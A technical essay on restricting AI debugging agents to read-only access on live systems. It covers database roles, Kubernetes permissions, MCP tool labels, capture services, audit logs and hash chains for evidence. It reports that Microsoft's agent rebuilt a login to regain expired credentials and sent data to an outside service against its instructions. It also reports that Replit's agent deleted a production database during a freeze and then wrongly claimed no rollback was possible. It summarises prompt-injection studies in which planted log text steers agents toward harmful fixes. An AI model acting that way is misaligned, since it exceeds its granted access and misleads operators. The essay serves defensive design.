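| Static check on generated code | Code that the check recognises as a write | Whatever the check misses | Whoever maintains the check |

A read-only credential is the closest equivalent to a write blocker, the device that lets forensic examiners read a disk without changing it. Kubernetes permissions pair a verb, such as "get" or "delete", with a type of object, such as pods or their logs. If the agent's credential allows only reading, Kubernetes rejects any request from the agent to delete a pod.

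Read-only access works only while the agent has no other credential. Microsoft describes an early test in which its operations agent, Azure SRE Agent, lost access to GitHub when a temporary token expired. The agent read the harness's source code, rebuilt the login procedure, prompted a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens for itself. Microsoft now runs code written by the model in a separate small virtual machine that never contains real credentials. Programs there receive a placeholder, which a proxy outside the machine swaps for a short-lived credential valid for one tool call, one destination and one operation.

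Databases offer several kinds of read-only access that are easy to confuse. Suppose the shop keeps its orders in a PostgreSQL database. A role is a database account with its own privileges. If a role may only read three tables, PostgreSQL rejects any attempt it makes to change them. A read-only transaction is a temporary mode that rejects commands such as INSERT, DELETE and DROP, but according to PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION*, a session can override its own read-only default. In the PostgreSQL mailing list thread *BEGIN WORK READ ONLY;* (Fuhr and Lane, 2006), Fuhr recommended the mode for preventing "oops" mistakes rather than for real security. An agent that writes its own SQL controls its session and can work around the mode, so the mode only protects the data from accidental changes.

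A database replica (unlike replica 7, which is a copy of a program) continuously receives changes from the main server, called the primary. PostgreSQL's *Hot Standby* describes connections to such a replica as strictly read-only, and no session can turn this off. But if the primary fails and the replica takes over, open sessions stay connected and can then make changes. Failovers tend to happen during incidents, when the agent is also connected. The shop can prevent the agent from making changes by also giving it a read-only role. PostgreSQL copies roles to the replica along with the data, so the restriction still applies after a failover.

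A snapshot on a separate machine gives the agent more freedom, because it can test a repair there without affecting customers. But the snapshot doesn't reflect later changes to the live system, and a disk snapshot doesn't include the contents of memory.

A read-only mount lets the agent read a set of files while the operating system blocks changes to them. It also prevents a search from updating access times on ten thousand files. But Linux may still write to the disk while mounting it. After a crash, Linux finishes any interrupted changes when it next mounts a disk that uses the common ext4 format, even read-only, unless the operator disables this.

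Typed tools give the agent a fixed set of functions instead of a shell that accepts any command. *7 Essential Guardrails for Building AI SRE Agents* (Meesala, 2026) gives examples such as a function that takes a service name and a number of minutes and returns the recent deployments. The model can't use that function to delete anything. The drawback is that the agent can't run a query that nobody foresaw, and unusual faults often require one. A reasonable compromise is to give the agent typed tools on the live system, and a full shell only on a machine that holds a snapshot or a restored checkpoint.

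Even then, the agent may be able to take a blocked action by another route. Microsoft found that an action blocked in one tool was still possible through another way of running commands. Whoever sets up the agent therefore has to check whether it can restart replica 7 by any route, including a deployment tool or the cloud provider's console.

Static checks inspect code before it runs. The better ones parse a query into its grammatical parts instead of searching for forbidden words, but they still have to predict what a database will do with every query a model might write. They work better on a fixed set of tools, which developers can check once. The security training organisation SANS describes an entry in its 2026 contest for forensic agents whose read-only access was "enforced by the build itself". For queries that a model writes during an incident, a static check can catch obvious mistakes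 early, but the database role has to enforce read-only access.

### Why a read-only label enforces nothing

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to outside programs. A program that offers tools, called an MCP server, can attach labels to each tool. One label, readOnlyHint, marks a tool that doesn't modify its environment.

A tool's author writes its read-only label, and nothing in the Model Context Protocol checks it. The protocol's maintainers note that an untrusted server can mark a tool read-only and delete files anyway (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They distinguish a hint, which informs a decision, from a contract, which is enforced, and they leave guarantees to permissions, network controls and sandboxes. During the original design, co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked what use a client could make of a label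 it can't trust. The maintainers settled on telling clients to distrust labels unless they come from a trusted server.

Wrongly labelling a tool read-only does more harm than leaving it unlabelled. By default, clients should assume that an unlabelled tool can modify and destroy data. They may run a tool labelled read-only without a confirmation prompt, so a false label can remove a person's chance to notice that the tool is about to change something.

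An honest author can also mislabel a heap-dump tool as read-only because it changes no data, even though it pauses the program for 17 seconds. A label can also go out of date. Microsoft found that an MCP server could silently extend what its tools do after a team had approved it, and that the protocol had no way to detect this. A harness can store a copy of each approved tool description and stop if the description changes. This check won't detect code changes that leave the description the same, so the server should still run with credentials that can only read.

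### Two read-only modes that allowed changes

The AI company Anthropic published an MCP server for PostgreSQL as a reference for other developers. The server ran each query inside a read-only transaction, which was meant to let an agent query a database without changing anything. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) showed that a caller could exit that transaction and then delete tables.

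The researchers recommended a database role with restricted privileges, which would have prevented the deletion even outside the transaction. They also changed the server to accept one statement per call and to open a new session each time. Without new sessions, several callers could share one connection, and even a caller with a restricted role could change the connection's settings in a way that made other people's queries fail.

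The fix was slow to reach users. The server came out in November 2024, and a researcher first reported the flaw eight days later. Anthropic fixed the source code in May 2025 and archived the project, but the published packages stayed unpatched. In August 2025 people were still downloading the main package about 21,000 times a week.

Similar flaws have since turned up in other software. Sawicki's *CVE-2026-48774* reports one in "run_sql_readonly", a tool offered by ProxySQL, a program that sits in front of databases. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), a security bulletin from September, describes another in an Amazon MCP server that relied on an incomplete list of forbidden inputs, the same weakness NIST had pointed out in write blockers twenty years earlier. Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) reported that the same server's default read-only mode could allow operating-system commands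 to run on the database's machine if the database role had excessive privileges. Version 1.1.7 of the server fixes both flaws. In each bulletin, AWS calls a minimal database role the "strongest control", because the database then enforces the limit regardless of what SQL it receives.

In the Kubernetes case, the read-only permission itself allowed more than reading. The kubelet provides metrics and logs but can also run commands inside containers. Kubernetes used to cover most of these functions with one permission, called nodes/proxy, and administrators routinely gave its read-only form to monitoring tools. Helton showed that this form was enough to run commands in any pod on the nodes a tool could reach, and found the permission in 69 Helm charts, which are ready-made packages for installing software on Kubernetes. The Kubernetes project closed the report, saying the software was working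 as intended.

Kubernetes (2026) announced that release 1.36 makes separate permissions for metrics, logs, health checks and other functions a permanent feature. Administrators can now give a monitoring tool nodes/metrics and nodes/stats without letting it run commands. But nodes/proxy, the older permission that does allow commands, still works after an upgrade for any tool that already has it, so administrators have to replace it themselves. According to Kubernetes, these commands also weren't logged, so an engineer might later find a changed container and no record of who changed it.

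In both cases, security researchers were deliberately looking for a way around the restrictions, and an ordinary debugging agent may never find one. But it would be unwise to rely on an agent not trying, since Microsoft's agent rebuilt a login procedure just because its token had expired. Before connecting an agent, a team can log in with the agent's credentials and check that attempts to change a harmless test record and run a harmless command both fail.

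### Reads that change the system

Even if every layer works as designed, an agent can disturb a live system with actions that most engineers would call reading.

**Attaching a debugger.** A debugger such as gdb stops the whole process when it attaches and keeps it stopped until somebody tells it to continue. An engineer types a few commands and detaches, but an agent may have to wait for the model between commands. If the model takes eight seconds to choose each one, four commands stop replica 7 for 32 seconds, which is long enough to fail three health checks and trigger a restart. The agent should send all its commands as one script that detaches at the end, or debug a restored checkpoint.

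In many message queues, reading a message counts as delivering it. Amazon's SQS hides a message from other readers for 30 seconds by default after one receives it, and RabbitMQ can delete a message as soon as it sends it. If one malformed order is causing the checkout's errors, an agent that reads the queue to find it may remove both the evidence and a customer's purchase. Counting the waiting messages is usually safe, and Meesala lists queue depth among the useful read-only checks.

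Databases can behave in the same way. A program can follow changes in PostgreSQL through a replication slot, which works like a bookmark. PostgreSQL's *Logical Decoding Examples* includes a SELECT query that returns the latest changes and moves the bookmark past them, so the same query returns nothing the second time. Any program relying on that slot never receives those changes. A "peek" version of the query returns the same changes every time. The two functions' names differ by one word, and people confuse them. In *pg_logical_slot_get_changes needs clarification*, finzelj told PostgreSQL's documentation team about using the consuming version to look at the stream without realising that it was "destructive".

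A static check that approves every SELECT, the SQL command for reading, would also approve queries that call functions to do more than read. PostgreSQL's examples include a SELECT that calls a function to delete a replication slot. Another built-in function can end other users' sessions, even on a replica.

Privileges prevent most of this. The slot functions require special replication rights, and an ordinary role can end only sessions that belong to it. The agent should therefore have its own role, because if it used the checkout's role it could disconnect the checkout from its database. The shop's own functions also need review, because PostgreSQL lets every role call new functions by default, and some functions run with their owner's privileges.

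EXPLAIN ANALYZE can also change data. Engineers use it to find out why a statement is slow, but it runs the statement, so using it on a DELETE deletes the rows. A read-only transaction blocks this.

A heavy query competes with customers for the database's processor and disk. Running it on a replica helps, but there the query can conflict with a change arriving from the primary. PostgreSQL then either cancels the query or makes the change wait. While changes wait, everyone who reads from that replica sees old data, so an agent's query could make it look as if the checkout had stopped recording orders. An optional setting prevents many of these conflicts by making the primary keep deleted rows for longer, but this can make the primary's tables grow.

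Large sorts also write temporary files, even on a replica. This is a problem if the agent is investigating a full disk. If someone has deleted files by mistake, the temporary files may also overwrite data that a specialist could have recovered. A time limit on each query reduces all of these risks. The harness should enforce the limit itself, because a PostgreSQL session can change its own limit.

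Kubernetes normally treats **opening a shell in a container** as a write, which is sensible. A shell and everything run from it count towards the container's memory limit. Replica 7 is already close to its limit, so searching its log files from a shell could make Linux kill it. The shell may also have access to the program's passwords, including one that allows changes to orders. If the agent needs only the logs, it can read them through Kubernetes without entering the container.

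One common way to get a thread dump from a Java program is to have the program print it to its own output, which on Kubernetes goes to the log. If each dump takes 500 kB, about a hundred of them would replace all 50 MiB of logs that the node keeps for replica 7. Three dumps do little harm, but an agent that takes one every few seconds would erase the messages from when the leak began. Java's jcmd tool returns the dump to the caller instead.

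No general rule separates these actions from harmless reads, so somebody has to check what each of the agent's tools does to the system. NIST's definition is a good standard for this because it covers anything that could cause a modification and anything undefined. A tool that nobody has examined would therefore count as a write.

### Permission to capture and nothing else

A strict rule against writes prevents the agent from following the rule to capture first. A read-only agent can save anything it can read as text, such as logs, events, metrics and pod status. It can't create a heap dump, a checkpoint or a disk snapshot, because each requires the system to perform an action. In the checkout example, a read-only agent could diagnose the leak correctly and still lose the leaked objects when the platform kills replica 7.

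It is better to give a read-only agent one narrow extra permission, to create captures in a store where it can't change or delete them. General write access would also let it create captures, but would bring back all the other dangers that read-only access prevents. The agent shouldn't hold the credentials used to make the captures, because they allow too much. Kubernetes has a separate permission for checkpoints, nodes/checkpoint, but it applies to a whole node, so anyone who holds it can copy the memory of every container there, including those of unrelated services. A heap dump usually requires running a command inside the container, and permission to do that would let the agent run any other command too.

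A small capture service can hold these credentials instead. It is an ordinary program with no model in it, and it works in five steps:

1. The agent asks for a type of capture, such as a heap dump, and names the replica.
2. The service checks that the replica belongs to the checkout, that the disk has enough space, and that the agent hasn't reached its limit.
3. The service runs a fixed command that the agent can't edit.
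4. It names the file, computes a digest and copies the file to the evidence store.
5. It tells the agent the file's name, size and digest, or gives a clear reason for refusing.

The limit in step 2 matters because captures have side effects. An agent that took a heap dump of replica 7 every minute would freeze it for 28% of each minute and produce over 500 GB of files an hour. Two heap dumps per incident would be enough for most memory leaks, since an engineer can compare them to see which objects are increasing.

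Even without delete permission, an agent that can upload files to some storage services, including Amazon's S3, can overwrite an existing file by uploading another under the same name. The store therefore has to keep every version or reject names that already exist. S3 can also lock files for a fixed term, and in the strictest mode not even the account's owner can delete them early. The shop should choose the term carefully, because a heap dump from a checkout contains customers' details, which nobody can remove until the lock expires. Thirty days would probably give engineers enough time to study a leak.

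For the checkout, the permissions look like this:

| Action | Debugging agent | Capture service |
|---|---|---|
| Read the checkout's metrics, logs, events and pod status | Yes | Pod status only |
| Query the order database | Yes, on a replica with a read-only role | No |
| Take a thread dump, heap dump or checkpoint of a checkout replica | Only by asking the service | Yes, up to a limit |
| Add files to the evidence store | Only by asking the service | Yes |
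| Read a capture | Summaries only | Yes, to produce the summaries |
| Change or delete a capture | No | No |
| Run commands in a container | No | Fixed capture commands only |
| Isolate or restart a replica | No | No |

Giving the agent only summaries protects customers' privacy and also keeps the agent from finding the checkout's database password in a dump. With that password, it could change orders despite its own read-only role.

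Under these permissions, the agent can't take replica 7 out of traffic before the heap dump, as the three-minute plan requires. The dump would pause the replica for 17 seconds, and about 14 orders would reach it while it couldn't respond. Half of them would have failed anyway, so the shop would lose about seven orders because of the pause. With a checkpoint, which pauses the replica for a little over a second, it would lose at most one. The shop could reasonably accept either loss to keep the agent from changing traffic, or it could have a person approve the isolation first, if somebody can answer within a few minutes.

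## What can go wrong when an agent can only read

With these permissions, the debugging agent can't restart replica 7, delete its logs or overwrite a capture unless it has some other means of access. That prevents a lot of harm. Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, gave eight language models a debugging task with commands planted in cloud logs and error reports. The models had tools that seemed to run any command, but the test harness intercepted the commands, so none ran. When the prompt allowed the models to fix problems, they issued the planted command word for word in 0% to 86.2% of trials, depending on the model. When the prompt told them only to report their findings, the rate was under 2% for seven of the models and 30.0% for the eighth.

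A model can issue dangerous commands even without an attacker. One model did so in 44% of its trials with harmless logs, some of which described repairs that engineers had already finished. Read-only tools would have prevented these commands from changing the system.

An agent with read-only access can still leak data, repeat false information that somebody planted in a log, or give an engineer a wrong diagnosis. The team can also lose evidence, because volatile state keeps disappearing while the agent waits for permission to act. Read-only access may even increase some of these risks, because a team that thinks reading is safe is likely to let the agent read more and to check its work less.

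### Data that leaves the system

Microsoft describes two incidents in which Azure SRE Agent mishandled data without changing the system it was examining. In the first, the agent received an alert that included a screenshot but had no tool for reading images. It found a free text-recognition service on the public internet, uploaded the screenshot and read the text that came back. Its instructions prohibited sending data out, but the network allowed it. The screenshot was only a test image, but a real one could have shown customers' orders, and the outside service could have kept a copy.

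In the second incident, the agent found a password or similar credential in a customer's code repository. It quoted the credential in its findings and saved it to its memory with a note never to use it. The credential was now in two more places where nobody would think to look when replacing it.

Read-only permissions would not have prevented either incident. Microsoft now blocks outgoing connections by default, at a boundary the model can't alter, so if the agent tries to upload a picture, the request fails. Microsoft is also piloting a filter that removes secrets from tool results before the results reach the model, though it can remove only the secrets it detects.

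A crude filter can also hide evidence. Suppose replica 7 is still using an old database password while the other eleven replicas use a new one. If the filter replaces every password with the word "removed", the agent can't see the difference. A filter that gives each distinct secret its own label, such as "secret 1" and "secret 2", lets the agent see that replica 7's password differs from the others without revealing either password.

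When a secret such as a password gets into the findings, preserving evidence conflicts with protecting data. If the shop locks its investigation records for thirty days, nobody can remove the secret during that time. The best response is to change the password immediately and keep the record, because the old password is then useless to anyone who reads it. That doesn't work for customers' names and addresses, so the harness has to keep those out of the findings from the start.

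### Logs that outsiders can write in

A web service usually logs the details of a failed request, including some chosen by the visitor, such as the page address or username. Anyone can therefore put text into the logs without breaking in.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, tested whether an outsider could use this to steer an agent's diagnosis. Their tool sends faulty requests to a public website so that the telemetry records a false explanation of the errors and a harmful "fix". They tried it on three test applications, with two agent designs, two OpenAI models and three harmful fixes, such as going back to an old software version with known security holes. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times. On average, the agent proposed the attacker's fix in 90% of the trials.

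The agents in this experiment could run commands, but the researchers counted a trial as a success once the agent proposed the fix. A read-only agent can make the same proposal, and an engineer may then carry it out. Some agents also made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one trial, the agent looked up the web server's exact version, which the attacker had never mentioned, and added it to the explanation.

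In a smaller test, ordinary attempts to give the agent new orders all failed. The false explanations probably worked because they fitted the agent's task of finding a cause and a remedy. This also makes them hard to detect. Two filters for malicious prompts missed all of them, and a third caught 15%. Shah similarly found in 2026 that Microsoft's filter flagged one of 32 planted messages and Google's flagged none.

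Newer models seem harder to fool. The attack succeeded in 96% of trials with GPT-4o (2024) and 84% with GPT-4.1 (2025). In Shah's later test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command, but it issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of trials. Shah counted commands, so these figures don't measure how often a planted message would have changed the diagnosis.

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield. Before the agent goes into service, its operators send harmless marker text through every public entry point and note each telemetry field where it appears. While the agent works, the shield replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels, such as "User 12", always using the same label for the same value. The original logs stay unchanged, so people can still read them. None of the attacks worked when the researchers repeated them against the shield. On faults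 with no attack, the agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with the shield and 18 without it.

The shield covers only the fields that its operators identified in advance, and it doesn't protect against an attacker tampering with one of the agent's tools. It also hides the evidence when a visitor's input is the cause of the problem. If one customer's oddly formatted address keeps crashing the checkout, the agent can see that every crash involves the same label, but it can't see what is wrong with the address, so someone has to open the original log.

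Simpler defences help less. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, studied a model that had no tools and only classified security logs, summarised them or recommended a response. Their strongest defence cut the average success rate of planted text from 26.6% to 11.8%. Summaries were the most vulnerable, and one kind of planted text corrupted 96% of them without that defence and 38% with it. The corrupted summaries mostly left out the attack or played it down, which a person who reads only the summary can't notice. They tested one small, older model, so the exact rates may not apply to other models.

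A planted message can also lead directly to lost evidence. If the message blames the payment service, the agent may use up its permitted captures there while the platform kills replica 7.

### Wrong advice that a person follows

Agents also misdiagnose faults when nobody is trying to deceive them. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran nine agent designs, all using the same Qwen model from early 2026, on 500 faults in a test application. The agents named the right service in 42.6% to 79.6% of cases, depending on the design. One of the best designs rose from 79.2% to 90.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of Qwen. The same design scored 43.5% on a different set of faults with a third model. An accuracy figure from one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will do on another system or on real incidents. Meta's Diviner found the exact cause of real incidents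 less than half the time.

The 2025 model GPT-4.1 did worse on some tasks. In the no-attack runs without the shield, it never found the cause in the nine runs where that was the task, but it repaired the fault in four of the nine where repair was the task. Nine runs of each kind is a very small sample, but the results are a reminder that an agent can repair a fault without diagnosing it.

Lu and colleagues also looked at why diagnoses went wrong. In 30% to 44% of the failed runs they examined, depending on the model, the agent had taken silence or missing data as a sign of health. In 33% to 42% it had blamed the service with the most dramatic symptoms, and in 28% to 35% it had kept an early guess despite later evidence against it. The first error matters most here because lost evidence can cause it. After a restart, replica 7 has a flat memory graph and no errors, and an agent that arrives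 late may rule it out. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) proposes telemetry that would help by marking whether a gap means that nothing happened or that nothing was recording.

Agents can also stop looking too soon. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports that one agent often left some available files unread and tended to choose the first anomaly it found. In *ARGUS*, Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) built a read-only Kubernetes agent with a check against this. The harness rejects the agent's final report until it has gathered a minimum set of evidence for that type of alert, and the prompt includes an instruction to write "Unknown" where it has no evidence. The agent named the correct cause for all ten test faults.

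A wrong diagnosis from a read-only agent does damage only if somebody acts on it. The six on-call engineers whom Senja and colleagues interviewed trusted the agent's diagnoses but doubted its recommended fixes. Larger studies of other kinds of work are less reassuring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data with AI help were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. On-call engineers know their systems better than most people know a labelling task, but they are in more of a hurry. None of these studies measured how often engineers carry out a wrong recommendation during an incident.

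*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that explanations can make people rely on an AI too much, but reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. People also rely on the AI less when they have to decide for themselves before seeing its recommendation. An on-call engineer could write down a suspected cause before opening the agent's report, which would take perhaps half a minute.

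Checking a report is easy only if it cites the right evidence. Google's read-only alert tool links each finding to its source data, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues. Agents don't reliably do this by themselves. In *APTInvestBench* (2026), eleven models investigated computer break-ins and had to cite the log records behind each conclusion. They retrieved sufficient evidence for 44.3% of the attackers' actions that the logs could establish, but cited sufficient evidence for only 25.0%.

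### Evidence that expires during the wait

In Microsoft's current production setup, the agent can read freely, but a person must approve every change, and the system blocks deletions. At three in the morning, that person may need twelve minutes to wake up, log in and read the request. By then replica 7's memory and its logs from the time of the alert are gone, unless the agent exported the logs and asked the capture service for a memory dump while it waited.

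The request can also go out of date. After twelve minutes, the name "replica 7" refers to a new process that has hardly begun to leak. An engineer who approves the original restart would interrupt customers for no benefit and erase evidence of the next leak's early stage. A request should include the process's start time, and the harness should cancel the request if that process has ended.

### Comparing the risk with and without write access

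Requiring a person to make the changes prevents some wrong fixes but slows down all the right ones. A rough calculation shows when this is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that the agent chooses a harmful fix, H the cost of carrying it out, and a the chance that a person approves it anyway. Let D be the wait in minutes and c the cost of each minute. An agent that makes its own changes causes an expected harm of p × H. With a read-only agent, the expected harm is p × a × H + c × D. Read-only access is therefore better when

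c × D < p × (1 − a) × H

In other words, the wait has to cost less than the mistakes that the person catches.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the agent is wrong one time in five, and its typical mistake is to restart the order database, which stops the whole checkout for ten minutes at $3,000 a minute. If the person catches half of these mistakes, the human step prevents an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × $30,000 = $3,000 of harm per incident. If each lost order costs $5, replica 7 costs the shop $125 a minute, so waiting up to 24 minutes for the person is worthwhile. If the whole checkout is down, the limit is one minute, which hardly any on-call engineer could meet.

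The result depends heavily on how carefully the person checks. The limit for replica 7 rises to about 43 minutes if they catch nine mistakes in ten, but waiting for their approval prevents no harm if they approve everything.

Counting the value of lost evidence can change the comparison. The table uses the earlier estimate that a memory dump is worth $12,000, and assumes that half the time, an agent with write access restarts the replica without first capturing one. Orders stop failing after ten minutes, when the platform restarts the replica, and the engineer responds after twelve.

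| Expected harm per incident (illustrative) | Agent makes changes itself | Read-only, no captures | Read-only with capture service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fixes | $6,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Orders lost during the wait | $0 | $1,250 | $1,250 |
| Lost evidence | $6,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| Total | $12,000 | $16,250 | $4,250 |

Read-only access without captures is the worst of the three here, because the engineer always arrives after the memory is gone. If the engineer responded in three minutes and copied the memory first, the total would be only $3,375. With the capture service, about 70% of the remaining harm comes from wrong fixes that a person approved, so the shop would then gain more from making the agent's advice easier to check than from removing more permissions.

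The ranking could change, though. If the harness forced the agent in the first column to capture before every restart, its total would drop to $6,000. If that agent were also wrong only one time in twenty, its total would fall to $1,500, below the $2,000 for the read-only agent with captures. The table leaves out data leaks, which are possible in all three arrangements, and correct advice that a suspicious engineer rejects.

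### Whether read-only should be the default

Several researchers favour starting with read-only access. Shah recommends giving a debugging agent the fewest tools it needs and requiring a person to confirm any change. Senja and colleagues would prioritise diagnosis and treat proposing commands as a separate function that needs explicit authorisation. Zhao and colleagues also want read and write access kept separate. An agent can provide much of the benefit without write access. In a controlled comparison at Google, showing on-call engineers an AI-generated hypothesis cut the average time to mitigation by 10%, and people still made the changes.

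Microsoft, which sells Azure SRE Agent, argues that restriction is "only half the answer", because if every meaningful action needs approval, a person is still operating the system "one click at a time". Microsoft would rather put strong controls where the agent can't reach them and let low-risk actions go ahead unattended. It is building an independent guard that scores each proposed action by what it does, what it affects and how current the supporting evidence is. Microsoft calls this the least settled part of its design.

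Microsoft's own incidents support only part of this argument. The uploaded image and the copied secret show that a read-only agent also needs limits on its network access and the data it sees. They don't show that an agent should make changes, and read-only access would have prevented another incident, in which the agent wrongly shut down a virtual machine. The better argument for write access is the harm done by waiting, which is large when the whole checkout is down and small when one replica in twelve is failing. The shop could reasonably begin with read-only access and captures, record how long approvals take and how often engineers reject the agent's advice, and use those figures to decide which changes the agent may make alone.

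## Recording each step

The shop can collect those figures only if it records what the agent did, what it recommended and how people responded. An engineer who opens replica 7's heap dump the next morning needs the same record to know which process the dump came from and what the agent had already done to that process.

### What an entry contains

Microsoft suggests testing whether any platform that runs agents can show, for every action with serious consequences, who requested it and under what authority, what the action was, what it targeted, what data it involved, and what evidence justified it. A debugging record also needs the exact command, the times, the full result, the versions of the model and its prompt, the hypothesis the agent was testing, and a digest of every captured file.

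Here are three entries from an invented run on the checkout. The digests are shortened.

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Debugging agent, after the memory alert | Debugging agent, same run | On-call engineer, after reading the agent's report |
| Authority | Agent's read-only account | Capture service's account | Engineer's own account |
| Exact command | `container_memory_working_set_bytes{pod=~"checkout-.*"}`, 01:00:00 to 02:00:00, one value a minute | `jcmd 1 GC.heap_dump /captures/r7.hprof` | `kubectl delete pod checkout-7` |
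| Target | Metrics store | Replica 7, process started 30 Nov, 09:14:02 | Replica 7, process started 30 Nov, 09:14:02 |
| Time (UTC) | 02:00:06 to 02:00:07 | 02:00:31 to 02:02:14 | 02:06:40 to 02:06:52 |
| Result | Replica 7 rising all hour, other eleven flat; full result stored | 8.6 GB file, now in the evidence store | Pod deleted |
| Hypothesis | Only replica 7 is leaking | A cache is keeping abandoned baskets | None given |
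| Model and prompt | Build 1109, prompt 41 | Build 1109, prompt 41 | None |
| Digest | Result: 5d20…b83c | File: 9c41…e07b | None |

The exact command matters most in entry 3. The engineer would probably call it a restart, but deleting a pod also deletes its local logs and the record of why its containers stopped. No entry shows anyone exporting this evidence first, so the next investigator knows that it is gone and when it was deleted.

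The engineer typed that command without going through the agent, so the harness had to copy the entry from the Kubernetes audit log. The copy is worth making because Brezinski and Killalea tell investigators to note who was present, what those people were doing, what they observed and how they reacted. The agent also needs its own account. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require this at Google, mainly to limit what an agent can do, but it also makes the record clearer, because Kubernetes would list the agent and the engineer under one name if they used the same account.

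Entries from several machines can appear in the wrong order if the machines' clocks disagree. Brezinski and Killalea advise recording how far each system's clock differs from UTC. Suppose the payment service's clock is three seconds fast, so it stamps an error 02:00:05 that happened at 02:00:02. The checkout, whose clock is correct, stamps its own error 02:00:04. When the entries are sorted by timestamp, the checkout seems to have failed first, although the payment service failed two seconds earlier.

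The harness should write one entry before it runs a command and another when the result arrives (the table merges the two). If the harness crashes halfway through a heap dump, the record still shows that the dump had started.

### Whether someone else could repeat the steps

Brezinski and Killalea want investigators to be ready to reproduce their methods precisely and to let independent experts test them. On a live system, only some steps meet this standard. The metrics query uses fixed times, so anyone can rerun it and get the same numbers as long as the data is still stored. If the agent had asked for "the last hour", the same query would return different numbers the next day.

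Nobody can repeat the heap dump, but a second engineer can confirm that the stored file matches its digest, run the same analysis tool on it and see whether the same cache holds the baskets. Nobody can repeat the pod's deletion either, so the best check is to compare the entry with what Kubernetes recorded.

The agent's choices are harder to reproduce. A model given the same prompt twice may choose different commands, since harnesses usually allow some randomness in its output, and the provider may withdraw that version of the model. If the log holds the prompt, the model version and every tool result, an engineer can at least reconstruct what information the model had at any step. They can also see, for example, that the agent stopped taking heap dumps on the day somebody changed the prompt. A fair test of the investigation is whether another person, or a different agent, reaches the same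 conclusion from the stored results, since a rerun can't reasonably be expected to make the same calls.

### Hash chains

A log is only useful as evidence if people can tell whether someone has edited it. A hash function turns data of any length into a short digest. With SHA-256, a common choice, nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that give the same digest. In a hash chain, the digest stored with each entry also covers the digest before it:

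h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, h_i is the digest stored with it, H is the hash function, and h_0 is an agreed starting value.

In a toy version small enough to check by hand, each entry is a number, and H multiplies the previous digest by 7, adds the entry and keeps the last three digits. The starting digest is 0.

| Entry | e_i | Calculation | Stored digest h_i |
|---|---|---|---|
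| 1, metrics query | 417 | 7 × 0 + 417 = 417 | 417 |
| 2, heap dump | 538 | 7 × 417 + 538 = 3,457 | 457 |
| 3, pod deletion | 902 | 7 × 457 + 902 = 4,101 | 101 |

Suppose someone swaps replica 7's dump for one from a healthy replica and edits entry 2 to match the new file, which changes e_2 from 538 to 539. Anyone who recalculates the chain now gets 458 for entry 2, but the log still has 457. The editor can change that stored digest to 458, but then entry 3 fails, because 7 × 458 + 902 = 4,108 gives 108 and the log has 101. If the editor changes entry 3's digest to 108 too, the log is consistent again. Only someone who kept the old final digest, 101, where the editor can't reach it will notice the change.

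With the toy function, the editor could keep the final digest at 101 by also changing entry 3 from 902 to 895, which cancels out the earlier edit. Finding such a replacement is infeasible in practice with SHA-256.

Removing entries from the end of the log is even easier. If someone removes entry 3, the other two still pass the check, and the log no longer shows that anyone deleted a pod. A copy of the latest digest in another account exposes the removal, because the copied digest is 101 and the last digest in the shortened log is 457. A SHA-256 digest is 32 bytes, so sending one after every entry adds up to 6.4 kB for a run of 200 calls. If the harness sends one only once a minute, someone could remove up to a minute of entries without being detected.

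The harness can also sign each digest with a secret key. One judge in the SANS contest said that an entry that kept such a key from the agent made it impossible for the agent to forge a verdict. Signing makes the chain much harder to rewrite, but somebody can still delete records from the end.

A chain cannot show that an entry was true when the harness wrote it. If the harness recorded the wrong replica, the chain preserves that mistake, and it has no entry for a command that never passed through the harness.

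### Custody of the heap dump

The digest shows whether the dump has changed. The chain of custody shows who had the chance to change it or read it. Brezinski and Killalea ask for the place, time and person of each discovery, collection and examination, for who had custody and how they stored the evidence, and for every transfer. For replica 7's dump, the record might run like this:

- 02:00:31: the capture service starts the dump on the node, at the agent's request.
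- 02:02:14: the capture service finishes copying it to the evidence store, and the digests match.
- 02:02:20: the analysis tool reads the dump and passes a summary to the model, which another company hosts.
- 09:20:00: an engineer downloads a copy to a laptop.

The laptop copy needs its own custody record from then on, including an entry for when the engineer deletes it. Sending the summary is also a transfer, since data about the shop's customers may have gone to an outside company even though the dump itself did not. If the agent starts sub-agents, each needs its own identifier so that the record shows which of them received the summary.

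This record can list the agent as a tool, with its version, but custody belongs to a person or team who is accountable for the evidence. The evidence store's ordinary access log records nearly all of this without extra work, and the organization should keep it on at all times in case an apparent memory leak turns out to be a break-in.

### The agent's own account

The harness has to write the log because it passes on each command and receives each result. When an agent reports on its own work, the model writes the report and may leave out a step, get a result wrong or describe a check it never ran. An incident in July 2025 shows how much can depend on such a report.

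Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an application with the AI agent from Replit, a platform for writing and hosting software. SaaStr reports that the agent deleted the production database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 of companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes. According to Lemkin's posts, collected in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), the agent then told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He wrote in the same thread that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

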